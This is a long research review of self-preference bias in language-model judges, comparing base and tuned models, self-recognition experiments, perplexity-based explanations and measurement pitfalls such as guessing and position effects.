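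Models that solved more problems were also better at picking the correct answer, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. The better models also chose their own answers more often, and those answers were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B chose its own answer on a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, that answer was correct more than 95% of the time.

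More capable judges also tended to have higher rates of harmful self-preference, which is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and the opponent's is right. On MATH500 the rate was 32.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, and on MMLU it was 30.1% and 73.5%. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more confident in their own answers even when those answers are wrong.

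Part of this pattern may come from which questions each model gets wrong. A strong model fails mainly on hard problems, where it's also most likely to misjudge the answers. When Roytburg and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers on MATH500 with other models' wrong answers, they found an excess of 20.0 points in favor of its own. That is a real preference, but it is far smaller than 86% suggests and is based on only 20 cases. The 86% is also an average that weights all seven opponents equally, and the figure against GPT-4o was 53%.

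The same selection would distort a comparison of base and tuned judges. If tuning helps a model solve the easy problems, its remaining mistakes will be on harder problems. Its rate of harmful self-preference could then rise even though its bias toward its own answers had not increased.

How an experiment treats undecided verdicts also matters. Chen, Wei and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge picked a different answer each time. A judge that always picks the first answer would therefore tie every time and show no harmful self-preference. Under the DBG method, tiny differences in the same judge's probabilities would decide every comparison. It might choose its own answer about half the time, and so look biased whenever that answer was the weaker one. If base models depend more on position than tuned ones do, recording ties will understate their self-preference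 relative to tuned models, while the DBG method may overstate it.

Dropping ties doesn't solve the problem. In a separate test of commercial models, Chen and colleagues had Claude-3.5-Haiku judge its own answers against those of tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Claude changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed on 46.4% of requests. On the rest, it chose its own answer 96.6% of the time, while the panel chose Claude's answer on 88.0% of all requests. But judges tend to be more consistent when one answer is clearly better. If Claude's answer was the better one in most of those clear cases, an unbiased judge would also have chosen it more than 88% of the time on them.

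### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

If guessing causes much of the apparent bias, letting a judge think first should reduce it. When Chen, Wei and colleagues asked five of their judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, harmful self-preference fell for all five on all three tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. The reduction was smaller on MMLU, where Qwen2.5-14B's rate fell from 68.4% to 63.3%. Models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning mostly had even lower rates.

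Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test with their control and called the results inconsistent. They report that reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models and on MMLU. In their own figures, however, the excess over the substitutes was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task, including all five on MMLU. The uncorrected probability did rise on MMLU for four of the five judges.

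The main disagreement is about mathematics. On MATH500, the average excess rose by about 6 points with reasoning, mostly because Qwen2.5-14B rose from −2.8 to 18.4. The average fell by about 10 points on MMLU and about 3 on programming. But the conditions with and without reasoning cover different sets of questions, so it isn't clear that reasoning itself caused the changes. On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-7B had 29 usable cases without reasoning and 148 with it.

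A comparison of base and tuned judges should give both the same chance to reason. Base models are less likely to follow an instruction to think first, so allowing reasoning could improve the tuned judge's verdicts while the base judge still answers without it. Chen and colleagues avoided this by asking every judge in their main comparison to answer with a single letter.

### Other differences between the two judges

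In the study, the base judges' prompts began with two worked judgments, which the tuned judges' prompts lacked. Adding such examples had little effect on tuned judges, but that doesn't show how base judges react to them. Base models rely on the examples to identify the task, so they may be more sensitive to which answers the examples favour. A better check would vary the examples given to base judges, or swap the labels A and B within them.

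A more basic problem is that the judge and the author change together. Chen and colleagues compare base Llama judging base answers with tuned Llama judging tuned answers, so a higher score after tuning might mean that the judge has become more partial to its own text, or that the tuned answers have some quality that many judges like and the panel undervalues. Having both models compare the base model's answers with the tuned model's keeps the texts the same, but then the base judge's own answers are weaker than the tuned judge's, which is when guessing distorts the scores.

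Length and style can make one set of answers more attractive to a judge, whoever wrote them. The 200-word limit prevents very long answers, but two answers can still differ in length. To test the effect of style, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. Base Llama-3.1-8B's score against base Llama-3.1-70B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when the answers were rewritten in the attractive style. The team took this as evidence that a shared style reduces self-preference.

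The guessing formula suggests a different explanation. Base Llama-3.1-8B gave itself 49.5% of the wins before the rewriting and 49.8% after it, much as if it had guessed throughout. The share of wins the panel gave it rose from 30.8% to 42.6%. The rewriting made the two sets of answers more equal, so guessing produced a lower score. When the tuned versions of the same two models were compared, the small model's score barely changed, from 8.6 to 8.3. The base judge looked twice as biased as the tuned one before the rewriting, but there was no meaningful difference afterwards.

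The panel may also introduce error by favoring tuned text. Roytburg and colleagues measured agreement between its members using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of members scored between 0.60 and 0.68, which is substantial agreement, but models with similar training could agree because they share a bias. Only human verdicts comparing base answers with tuned ones would settle whether the panel favors tuned text.

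### A sum that does not depend on the panel

Adding the two DBG scores in a pair also cancels the panel's errors when the pair is a base model and its own tuned version. If the base judge gives its own answers a share $a$ of the wins and the tuned judge gives its own a share $t$, the sum is $a + t - 1$. For Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, that is 43.8 + 82.0 − 100 = 25.8 points. This table gives the sums for all five models, calculated from the win rates that Chen and colleagues plotted.

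| Model | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.8 | +20.8 | +14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +1.2 | +18.7 | +12.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +24.4 | +16.4 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15.1 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −24.0 | −30.6 | −1.3 |

A positive sum means each version rated its own answers higher than the other version rated them. The Llama and Gemma sums are all positive, though Llama-3.1-70B's on AlpacaEval is close to zero. The Qwen sums are negative or near zero. Base Qwen2.5-72B gave its own AlpacaEval answers 5.7% of the wins, while tuned Qwen gave those answers 29.7%.

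Errors by the panel can't produce these differences between families, but a sum of 25.8 could come entirely from either the base judge or the tuned judge, or partly from both. Guessing can also affect the sum. If the base judge guesses on a share $e_b$ of the requests and the tuned judge on a share $e_t$, two unbiased judges will have a sum of $(e_b - e_t)(0.5 - g)$, where $g$ is the share of wins the base answers deserve. For Llama-3.1-8B, a base judge that guessed on about 80% of the requests and a tuned judge that never guessed would produce nearly all of the 25.8.

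Guessing is a poor explanation for Qwen2.5-72B's result of −24.0. The share of requests on which the tuned judge guesses would have to be about 76 percentage points higher than the base judge's, and base Qwen would still have underrated its own answers more than an unbiased judge could. Base Qwen may favor the style of a tuned assistant too strongly, or the worked examples in its prompt may have led it to do so.

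### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use substitute answers and have every version of a model judge the answers of all versions. All the judges would see the same prompt, including the worked examples. Gold labels would come from people or automatic checks. The substitutes would come from unrelated models at the same stage of training as the author, and would be about as long as the author's answers.

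For each judge $j$, the researchers would compute the excess

$$E_j = \text{average of } \big[s_j(\text{own answer}) - s_j(\text{substitute})\big],$$

where $s_j$ is the probability the judge gives an answer when comparing it with a fixed reference answer. They would use only questions on which both the base and the tuned version had lost to that reference answer, so that neither judge faced a harder set of questions. The effect of tuning is then the difference between two differences, $E_{\text{tuned}} - E_{\text{base}}$. Guessing largely drops out of each excess, as does leniency if it applies equally to both losing answers.

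Having both judges compare the same answers shows whether a change comes from the judge or from the text. Suppose the tuned judge prefers the tuned answers to the substitutes by ten points. If the base judge prefers them by the same amount, the tuned answers are more appealing than the substitutes. If the base judge prefers them by only two points, the other eight come from a difference between the judges. Running the same comparison on versions saved just before and just after preference fine-tuning would isolate the effect of that step.

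The number of questions needed depends on how much the excess varies from one question to the next. Assume a standard deviation of 0.4 for each judge and no correlation between the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.4^2 + 0.4^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}000$$

questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a three-point change would take about 2,800.

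The sample sizes and significance levels that Roytburg and colleagues report imply standard deviations of about 0.3 or less for most judges that gave a verdict directly, but up to about 0.45 for judges that reasoned first. The experiment would need roughly 560 questions if the standard deviation is 0.3 and 1,270 if it is 0.45. Roytburg and colleagues tested only tuned judges, and base judges may be less consistent.

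The experiment uses only requests on which both versions lose, so it would have to start with many more than it needs. If each version loses half the time and the losses are unrelated, only a quarter of the requests qualify, and getting 1,000 would take about 4,000, eight times as many as Chen and colleagues used for each task. The judging would cost little. With one substitute per answer and each pair shown in both orders, the basic comparison needs about 8,000 verdicts for each model, and the exchange of answers doubles that. Human gold labels would cost more, but mathematics and programming tasks could avoid them because a program can check the answers.

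## Do tuned models recognise their own text better than base models?

Tuning could strengthen self-preference by making a judge better at recognising its own text, though a judge can also favour its own text without recognising it. Researchers have compared base and tuned versions of the same model more directly on recognition than on verdicts. In the Llama and OLMo families, tuned models respond differently to their own text, while base models mostly don't. But the tuned models often seem to detect the style of an assistant rather than anything specific to their own writing, and many fail when asked directly whether they wrote a text.

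### Asking a model what it wrote

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) made an early controlled comparison in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. (This is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery, who led the study of news summaries.) They had the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B write four kinds of text. Three were short: highlights of CNN and Daily Mail articles, one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (XSUM), and summaries or extracts of Wikipedia passages (DOLLY). For the fourth, the model read the beginning of a human text and continued it.

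The continuation task came from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in 2024 to study what models know about themselves and their circumstances. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Laine and colleagues' self-recognition results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance.

Ackerman and Panickssery used two tests. In the paired test, they gave the model its own text and someone else's, in both orders, and asked which one it had written. In the single-text test, they gave it one text and asked whether it had written it, yes or no. Both prompts included the source article and the original instructions. The single-text score is the share of cases in which the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one, so a model that rarely answers yes can still score well. Guessing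 would score 50%.

| Text | Tuned model, % correct | Base model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| XSUM | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| DOLLY | 52.3 | 49.5 |
| SAD | 65.8 | 48.5 |

The study's p-values imply about 400 comparisons for each kind of text, which gives the gap between the two models a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gaps on SAD (17.3 points) and XSUM (10.7) are well beyond chance, the gap on CNN (7.2) is borderline, and the gap on DOLLY (2.8) could easily be chance. The tuned model was still wrong about a third of the time on the kind of text where it did best.

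When the prompt left out the source article and instructions, the model's accuracy fell to 40.6% on the very short XSUM summaries, significantly worse than guessing, but hardly changed on the longer SAD texts (65.6%).

The paired test showed the same contrast. The tuned model could tell its own text from human text in all four sets. The base model could barely do so, if at all, even when it was given the tuned model's text instead of its own. So the difference comes at least partly from the model doing the judging, not just from tuned text being easier to spot.

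Length accounted for some of the tuned model's success. Its texts were typically 40% to 50% longer than the human ones, except on DOLLY, where they were shorter. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, the tuned model could still tell its own text from human text, though mostly less well. It largely lost the ability to tell its text from that of other assistants, such as GPT-4 and Claude. This matters for self-preference because a judge usually compares its own answer with another model's.

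The base model also used length, but it treated longer texts as someone else's even though its own CNN and XSUM texts were longer than the human ones. As a result, it did worse than it did on trimmed texts. It apparently separated the two groups by length but misidentified which group was its own. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore suggest that the tuned model's use of length may reflect real knowledge of how it writes.

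A model could also succeed without any such knowledge by picking whichever text is more predictable to it. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. The tuned model's own SAD continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs, so picking the text with lower perplexity would have given almost perfect accuracy. But the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's answers on those pairs was −0.04, and it did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison.

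After setting aside length and perplexity as explanations, Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the tuned model learned its own style in post-training. A base model has had no exposure to its own output, whereas Meta trained the tuned Llama 3 models partly on answers written by earlier versions. But this argument relies on elimination, and another explanation also fits. Post-training may teach a model what assistants sound like and that it is one. That would explain why the tuned model could tell its text from a person's but mostly not from another assistant's.

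### A signal the base model doesn't use

A base model might also fail these tests because it doesn't understand the question. To answer "Did you write this?", the model has to take "you" to mean itself, and nothing in pretraining establishes that. Chen and colleagues' base judges needed worked examples even to give verdicts.

Ackerman and Panickssery found some support for this explanation in the tuned model's internal activity. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly, each with one text by the model and one by a human, and averaged the difference in activity between the two. This gave them a direction they could add to the model's activity or remove from it. Adding enough of it made the model label nearly every text as its own, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Removing it altogether cut the share of texts labelled as its own from about 50% to under 30%.

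Activity along this direction was also higher for self-written text in the base model. But it correlated with the answer only in the tuned model, and only weakly (0.11 for the model's own SAD texts and −0.13 for human ones). Removing the direction from the base model did not change its answers. So the base model appears to carry some of the relevant information but not to use it when answering whether it wrote a text. Tuning may have done more to link the text to "me" than to add the ability to tell texts apart.

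The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. The direction seems more likely to detect assistant-style writing than one model's habits.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence news summaries, and close to zero for human ones. But it gave summaries by its base version about the same probability as its own. It also failed to recognise text it had written in an unusual voice. When G. told the model to write summaries as a particular character and then asked it, as the ordinary assistant, whether it had written them, the probability was 0.89 for a librarian and 0.05 for a pirate.

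The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment used one model and only about 30 summaries per condition, but the difference between librarian and pirate is too large to be due to chance. The model's answers seem to reflect whether its default assistant persona would have written the text. The experiment used only the tuned model as the reader, so it can't show whether the base model would behave differently.

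### Confidence as a sign of recognition

Researchers can avoid the problem of the question altogether by measuring the model's predictions as it reads. *From Simulation to Enaction*, by G. and Jack Lindsey, uses output entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers, which means it was almost certain of each next token. On web text the median was 1.74 nats, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between six equally likely tokens.

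That comparison mixes authorship with the type of text, so G. and Lindsey ran a more controlled one. Five tuned models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi, with 27 to 72 billion parameters) answered the same 20 general questions, such as how vaccines work. The tuned Llama then read all the answers as the assistant's turn in a chat, as the user's turn, and as plain text. In every format its entropy was lowest on its own answers, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. Base Llama showed no such gap on the same texts.

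When all five models read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had simply been easier to predict, the other models would also have been most confident on them. If each model's lowest value fell at random, all five would have their lowest entropy on their own answers about once in 3,000 experiments. The pattern also held when every model wrote and read as a pirate or as a scientist.

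Unlike the small Llama in the trimmed paired test, these models distinguish their own text from other assistants' text, at least in their predictions. Size may partly explain the difference. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A gap of 0.4 nats is about the difference between choosing among three equally likely tokens and choosing between two. G. and Lindsey tested only two or three models at each size.

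Whether this counts as recognition depends on what the word requires. A model that becomes more confident on its own text is responding to who wrote it, but it may be doing so only because the text is easy for it to predict. To see how that could work, G. and Lindsey gave Llama a fixed passage, added one more token and recorded how its entropy changed. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $H'$ the entropy after it, and $S$ the token's surprise (minus the log of the probability the model had given it), the results roughly followed

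$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

A token that the model samples from its own predictions has, on average, a surprise equal to $H$. The first term is therefore positive for a token more surprising than expected and negative for one less surprising. The constant $a$ was similar in the base and tuned models, so predictable text led to more confident predictions in both. However, $\beta$ was near zero for the base model and for the tuned model reading web text. It was strongly negative for the tuned model in a chat, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

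So tuning seems to amplify something the base model already does. In a separate test, base Llama generated text at low temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens. Its entropy fell as it generated, because each predictable token made the next prediction more confident.

### When the effect appears in training

For each stage of OLMo-3 32B's training, G. and Lindsey compared the model's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on the answers of the five other models.

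| Version | Assistant's turn | User's turn and plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After SFT | More confident on its own text | Less confident on its own text |
| After DPO | More confident on its own text | More confident on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Gap widens | Gap widens most |

SFT alone produced the effect, but only when the chat format marked the text as the assistant's. After DPO, the effect also appeared in the other formats. This result is relevant because DPO is a form of preference fine-tuning, but each training stage builds on the earlier ones, and the evidence comes from a single sequence of models.

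The early appearance of the effect is surprising because SFT and DPO are off-policy, meaning they train a model on a fixed set of texts rather than on text it generates as it learns. This doesn't obviously reward the model for recognising its own output. It would have been less surprising for the ability to emerge during reinforcement learning, which does use the model's own answers.

G. and Lindsey suggest, as a possibility, that training on assistant answers makes a model more confident whenever it reads or writes as the assistant. Its own answers would then contain more predictable tokens, which would make its next predictions more confident still. If this is right, a model doesn't need practice with its own output to respond to it differently, which weakens the inference that Ackerman and Panickssery drew from the base model's failure. But the model's confidence and its explicit answers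 could have different causes.

The result for base OLMo is less certain than the others. Its own texts were compared only with texts from tuned assistants, and base models usually write less predictably than tuned ones. This difference could hide an advantage that base OLMo has on its own text. The experiment with base Llama doesn't settle the matter either, because the "own" text there came from the tuned version. A fair test would have a base model read its own text and text from other base models, and neither experiment did this.

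### Explicit reports work differently

A model that is more confident on its own text doesn't necessarily use that confidence when asked who wrote it. G. and Lindsey studied this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by sometimes writing the beginning of its answer. For example, they might ask it to think of a food and start its answer with "Haggis is". They told the model beforehand that this could happen and asked it to report, after answering, whether it had.

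In the five topics where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone else had written the opening. The researchers then replaced the model's internal record of the open question with the record from a question about haggis. The probability dropped below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth, although the text of the answer was unchanged. When the model had chosen the food and written the whole answer, the same replacement could make it report an insertion when there had been none. The model was apparently comparing the answer with the one it had planned.

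The researchers split the change into a part that carried information about entropy and surprise, and the remainder. The first part alone had no effect on the report, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. In this task, therefore, explicit reports do not depend on the signals behind the model's confidence. This could explain why perplexity predicted so little of the small Llama's answers about authorship.

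A judge can't use the same check on an unsigned answer from an earlier conversation, because it has no stored plan to compare the answer with. The tests with short summaries are more relevant to that situation, and the separation looks less complete in them. G. pushed the activity of the same 70B model along a direction related to entropy and moved its claims of authorship from about 5% to 99%, for both its own and human summaries. Most of the effect came from changing the activity at the words before the summary rather than at the summary itself.

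But low entropy alone doesn't make the model identify a text as its own. Its predictions had very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it assigned almost no probability to having written them.

### Tests that tuned models fail

Several studies of tuned models alone find little or no self-recognition. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, had ten models write questions meant to reveal which model was answering. Each model then answered the questions and tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. Some models were right more than 90% of the time on particular questions, usually because their answers had a distinctive opening, refusal or format. Across all the questions, though, the models mostly picked the answer that seemed best. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about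 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only 30% of the time.

When Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written, the overall pattern stayed the same. A strong model can therefore appear to recognise its own text just by choosing the better answer. Any paired test has this problem, so tests that show one text at a time deserve more weight.

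Newer models did no better in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. When asked whether they had written a given text, they were right 82.1% of the time on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. Answering "no" every time would have scored 90%. When asked which of the ten models had written a text, they were right 10–11% of the time, and guessing would have scored 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

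These scores depend on how readily models claim authorship as well as how well they recognise their own text. GPT-5 almost never claimed to have written a text, and in one case its reasoning was that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues note that developers may have trained some models not to claim authorship. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 4% after its own texts and 2% after everyone else's would say no every time and fail this test, yet it would get a perfect score on Ackerman and Panickssery's measure.

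Reluctance can't explain every failure. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three models with about 8 billion parameters one text at a time, and the models' average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%. When the researchers sorted the texts by the models' internal activity and adjusted the answers to match, accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%. They conclude that the models can tell their own text from other text but don't express it.

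That conclusion may overstate the models' abilities. Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread* that simple word counts separated AI text from human text as well as the models' internal activity did, so a difference in that activity may show only that the texts differ.

Laubrock also provides the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the view that tuning improves recognition. He used the same plain prompt to ask six base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their tuned versions whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The AI texts came from other models, so this did not test self-recognition. But if a tuned model recognises its own text mainly because the text sounds like an assistant, the model should do well on this task too.

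The tuned versions did worse than their base models in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average drop was 0.34 on a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing. For a model that starts at zero, a drop that size would cut its chance of rating a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one from 50% to about 40%. Where Laubrock could follow the stages of post-training, most of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The results depended a good deal on the prompt's wording, and only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a drop under all three wordings he tried.

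Part of the explanation may be that AI text has no single set of distinguishing features. A classifier that Laubrock trained on the internal activity of Gemma or Qwen models reading newspaper articles mislabelled more than half of short chat messages. A model that relies on a fixed set of cues to identify AI text will therefore do well on some texts and worse than chance on others. The tuned Llama could have succeeded on CNN, XSUM and SAD partly because those texts happened to fit its cues, just as the base model scored low on untrimmed summaries because it relied on a wrong assumption about length.

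Larger models may be better at detecting AI-written text than their labels suggest. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. But when Laubrock ranked the messages by Claude's confidence ratings, an AI message ranked as more AI-like than a human one in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5.4, the range was 53% to 73%.

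He also put correctly labelled examples before each text, to check whether the models had simply misunderstood what to look for. With 16 examples, most models improved, both base and tuned, but the base model still did better than its tuned version in all five comparisons he could make. Nobody appears to have given base models such examples when asking whether they wrote a text themselves, so some of their failure on that question may come from not knowing how to answer it.

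## Does finding a text familiar make a judge favour it?

Tuned models are more confident than base models when they read their own text, and there are two explanations of how this could affect their verdicts. A judge may identify an answer as its own and favour it for that reason (the recognition account), or it may favour any text it finds predictable, which its own text usually is (the familiarity account). Both accounts have some support, but nobody has tested either by comparing a tuned judge with its base version.

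### Training a judge to recognise itself

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognising its own text makes a judge favour it. They changed how well the judge recognised its text and checked whether its preferences changed too. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people. One prompt asked which summary it had written, and another asked which it preferred. The score is the average probability the model gave its own summary, so 0.5 means no bias towards either summary.

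The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on half the articles to answer the authorship question, and tested them on the rest. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These are some of the scores for GPT-3.5.

| Training | XSUM: recognition / preference | CNN: recognition / preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 / 0.582 | 0.481 / 0.431 |
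| Authorship, on XSUM | 0.896 / 0.898 | 0.738 / 0.750 |
| Authorship, on CNN | 0.764 / 0.787 | 0.959 / 0.970 |
| Length, on CNN | 0.574 / 0.572 | 0.169 / 0.188 |
| Vowel count, on CNN | 0.608 / 0.586 | 0.176 / 0.171 |
| Readability, on CNN | 0.450 / 0.416 | 0.617 / 0.629 |

Authorship training on CNN articles more than doubled GPT-3.5's preference for its own CNN summaries, and the effect carried over to XSUM. Recognition and self-preference also rose and fell together in the control models. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes self-preference. They also checked whether the training had improved the models' summaries, which would have justified a stronger preference. Excluding a few runs that damaged the model's writing, judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

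But the controls also fit a simpler explanation, that authorship training taught GPT-3.5 to pick its own summary in answer to any question that calls for "1" or "2". The model trained to pick the longer summary gave its own CNN summaries 0.169 when asked which it had written and 0.188 when asked which it preferred, so it may have picked the longer one whatever the question. The prompts differ by only a few words, and all of them call for "1" or "2". Some of the trained models produced only those two characters when asked to write a summary. If authorship training had the same effect, the rise in preference is only weak evidence of how an ordinary judge reaches its verdicts.

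GPT-3.5 learned to tell its own summaries from human ones more reliably, but it improved little at telling them from GPT-4's. When it was given one XSUM summary at a time and had to answer yes or no, its recognition score rose from 0.581 to 0.778 against human summaries and from 0.5 to 0.519 against GPT-4's.

The results for Llama 2 are weaker. Panickssery and colleagues write that both models passed 90% accuracy after training, but Llama 2's highest recognition score after authorship training was 0.793. After it trained on XSUM, its recognition score on that dataset fell from 0.514 to 0.454. Training it to count vowels raised its self-preference on CNN to 0.903, compared with 0.788 for authorship training.

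In another test, which needed no training, the team labelled each summary with its author's name and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries dropped from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones. On CNN it dropped only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels barely affected Llama 2's preference. So information about authorship can change a verdict, at least for some judges on some texts.

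None of this measures the effect of preference fine-tuning. All three models had already been through post-training, and the extra training taught them to identify authors, not to prefer better answers. At most, the experiment shows what could happen if preference fine-tuning improved recognition. It also had no gold labels. When Roytburg and colleagues added them, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 showed excess preference for its own losing summaries.

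### Why a ranking of judges can't isolate RLHF

The bias measure on which GPT-4 scored highest of eight judges, from Wataoka and colleagues, applies a fairness criterion called equal opportunity. Number the two answers 0 and 1. Let $Y$ be the answer people preferred, $Y'$ the answer the judge preferred and $S$ the answer the judge wrote. The bias is

$$\text{Bias} = P(Y'=1 \mid S=1, Y=1) - P(Y'=1 \mid S=0, Y=1).$$

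The self-preference score is how often the judge agrees with people who preferred its own answer, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the rival's. For GPT-4, that is 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520.

Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, had the highest self-preference scores after GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B scored close to zero. Three other instruction-tuned models, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, scored below zero, meaning they underrated their own answers.

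The models in this list differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI used RLHF for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but their scores are far apart. Vicuna-13B scored high, although its developers used only supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The base model could matter too, since Vicuna and Koala both started from Meta's Llama, while oasst-pythia and dolly started from Pythia. Size may also matter, because the larger of the two Vicuna models scored higher after similar training.

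The metric also tends to give high scores to models that write good answers. Suppose GPT-4 were a perfect judge and people's votes were wrong at random 7% of the time. GPT-4 won 87.6% of the votes, so its answers would have to be better about 93.7% of the time. More than half of the votes for its rivals would then be mistakes, which GPT-4 would be right to reject. It would agree with 99.5% of the votes for its own answers and 47.2% of the votes for its rivals, giving a bias of 0.52, the same as the measured value. By the same logic, a perfect judge whose own answers were rarely better would get a negative score. That could help explain the bottom of the list, since those three models were among the weaker ones on Chatbot Arena. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because it wrote good answers but scored near zero.

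### Do judges prefer predictable text?

The judges in this experiment did not know who had written each answer, so Wataoka and colleagues looked for something in the text that could produce the bias. They chose perplexity. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

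The team grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often the judge picked the first answer in each group. They did the same for the human votes, because predictable answers might also be better. OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities needed for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so this analysis leaves out both models, including the judge with the highest bias.

Of the remaining six judges, both Vicunas, Koala and oasst-pythia favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. In all four, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. On average, all six models also assigned lower perplexity to their own answers than to other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may be a side effect of a general preference for familiar text. They found the same preference in several Llama models, but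 could not measure self-preference in those models because the dataset had none of their answers.

The results for oasst-pythia do not fit this conclusion well. The model favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own text was more predictable to it, yet its self-preference score was negative. Either something else outweighed familiarity or the score is misleading, as it could well be for a model that writes poorly.

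The evidence is also correlational. Judges tend to prefer long answers anyway, and a long answer full of stock phrases can have low perplexity because perplexity is averaged over tokens. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges that compare answers in different languages, found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log perplexity, which account for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judges also favoured some languages over others when perplexity was equal.

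### What tuning would do under each account

A simple version of the familiarity account takes the formula behind the DBG score and replaces the bias term with one for perplexity. With $\delta$ again standing for the gap in quality, the judge picks its own answer with probability

$$P(\text{own}) = \sigma(\delta + \beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \text{PPL}(\text{rival}) - \log \text{PPL}(\text{own}).$$

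$\beta$ measures how strongly the judge favours predictable text. Tuning could increase self-preference by widening the perplexity gap $\Delta$ or by raising $\beta$. If two answers are equally good and $\beta$ is 1, widening $\Delta$ from 0.1 to 0.4 would raise the judge's probability of picking its own answer from 52.5% to 59.9%.

But lower perplexity on a model's own answers is not enough to make it favour them more over other assistants' answers. If tuning makes every assistant's answers more predictable by the same amount, $\Delta$ and this self-preference stay the same. The judge would, however, favour assistants' answers more strongly over human ones.

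Wataoka and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences also lowers perplexity on the dialogue data. Supervised fine-tuning does lower it, but DPO works on relative probabilities, so its effect on perplexity is harder to predict.

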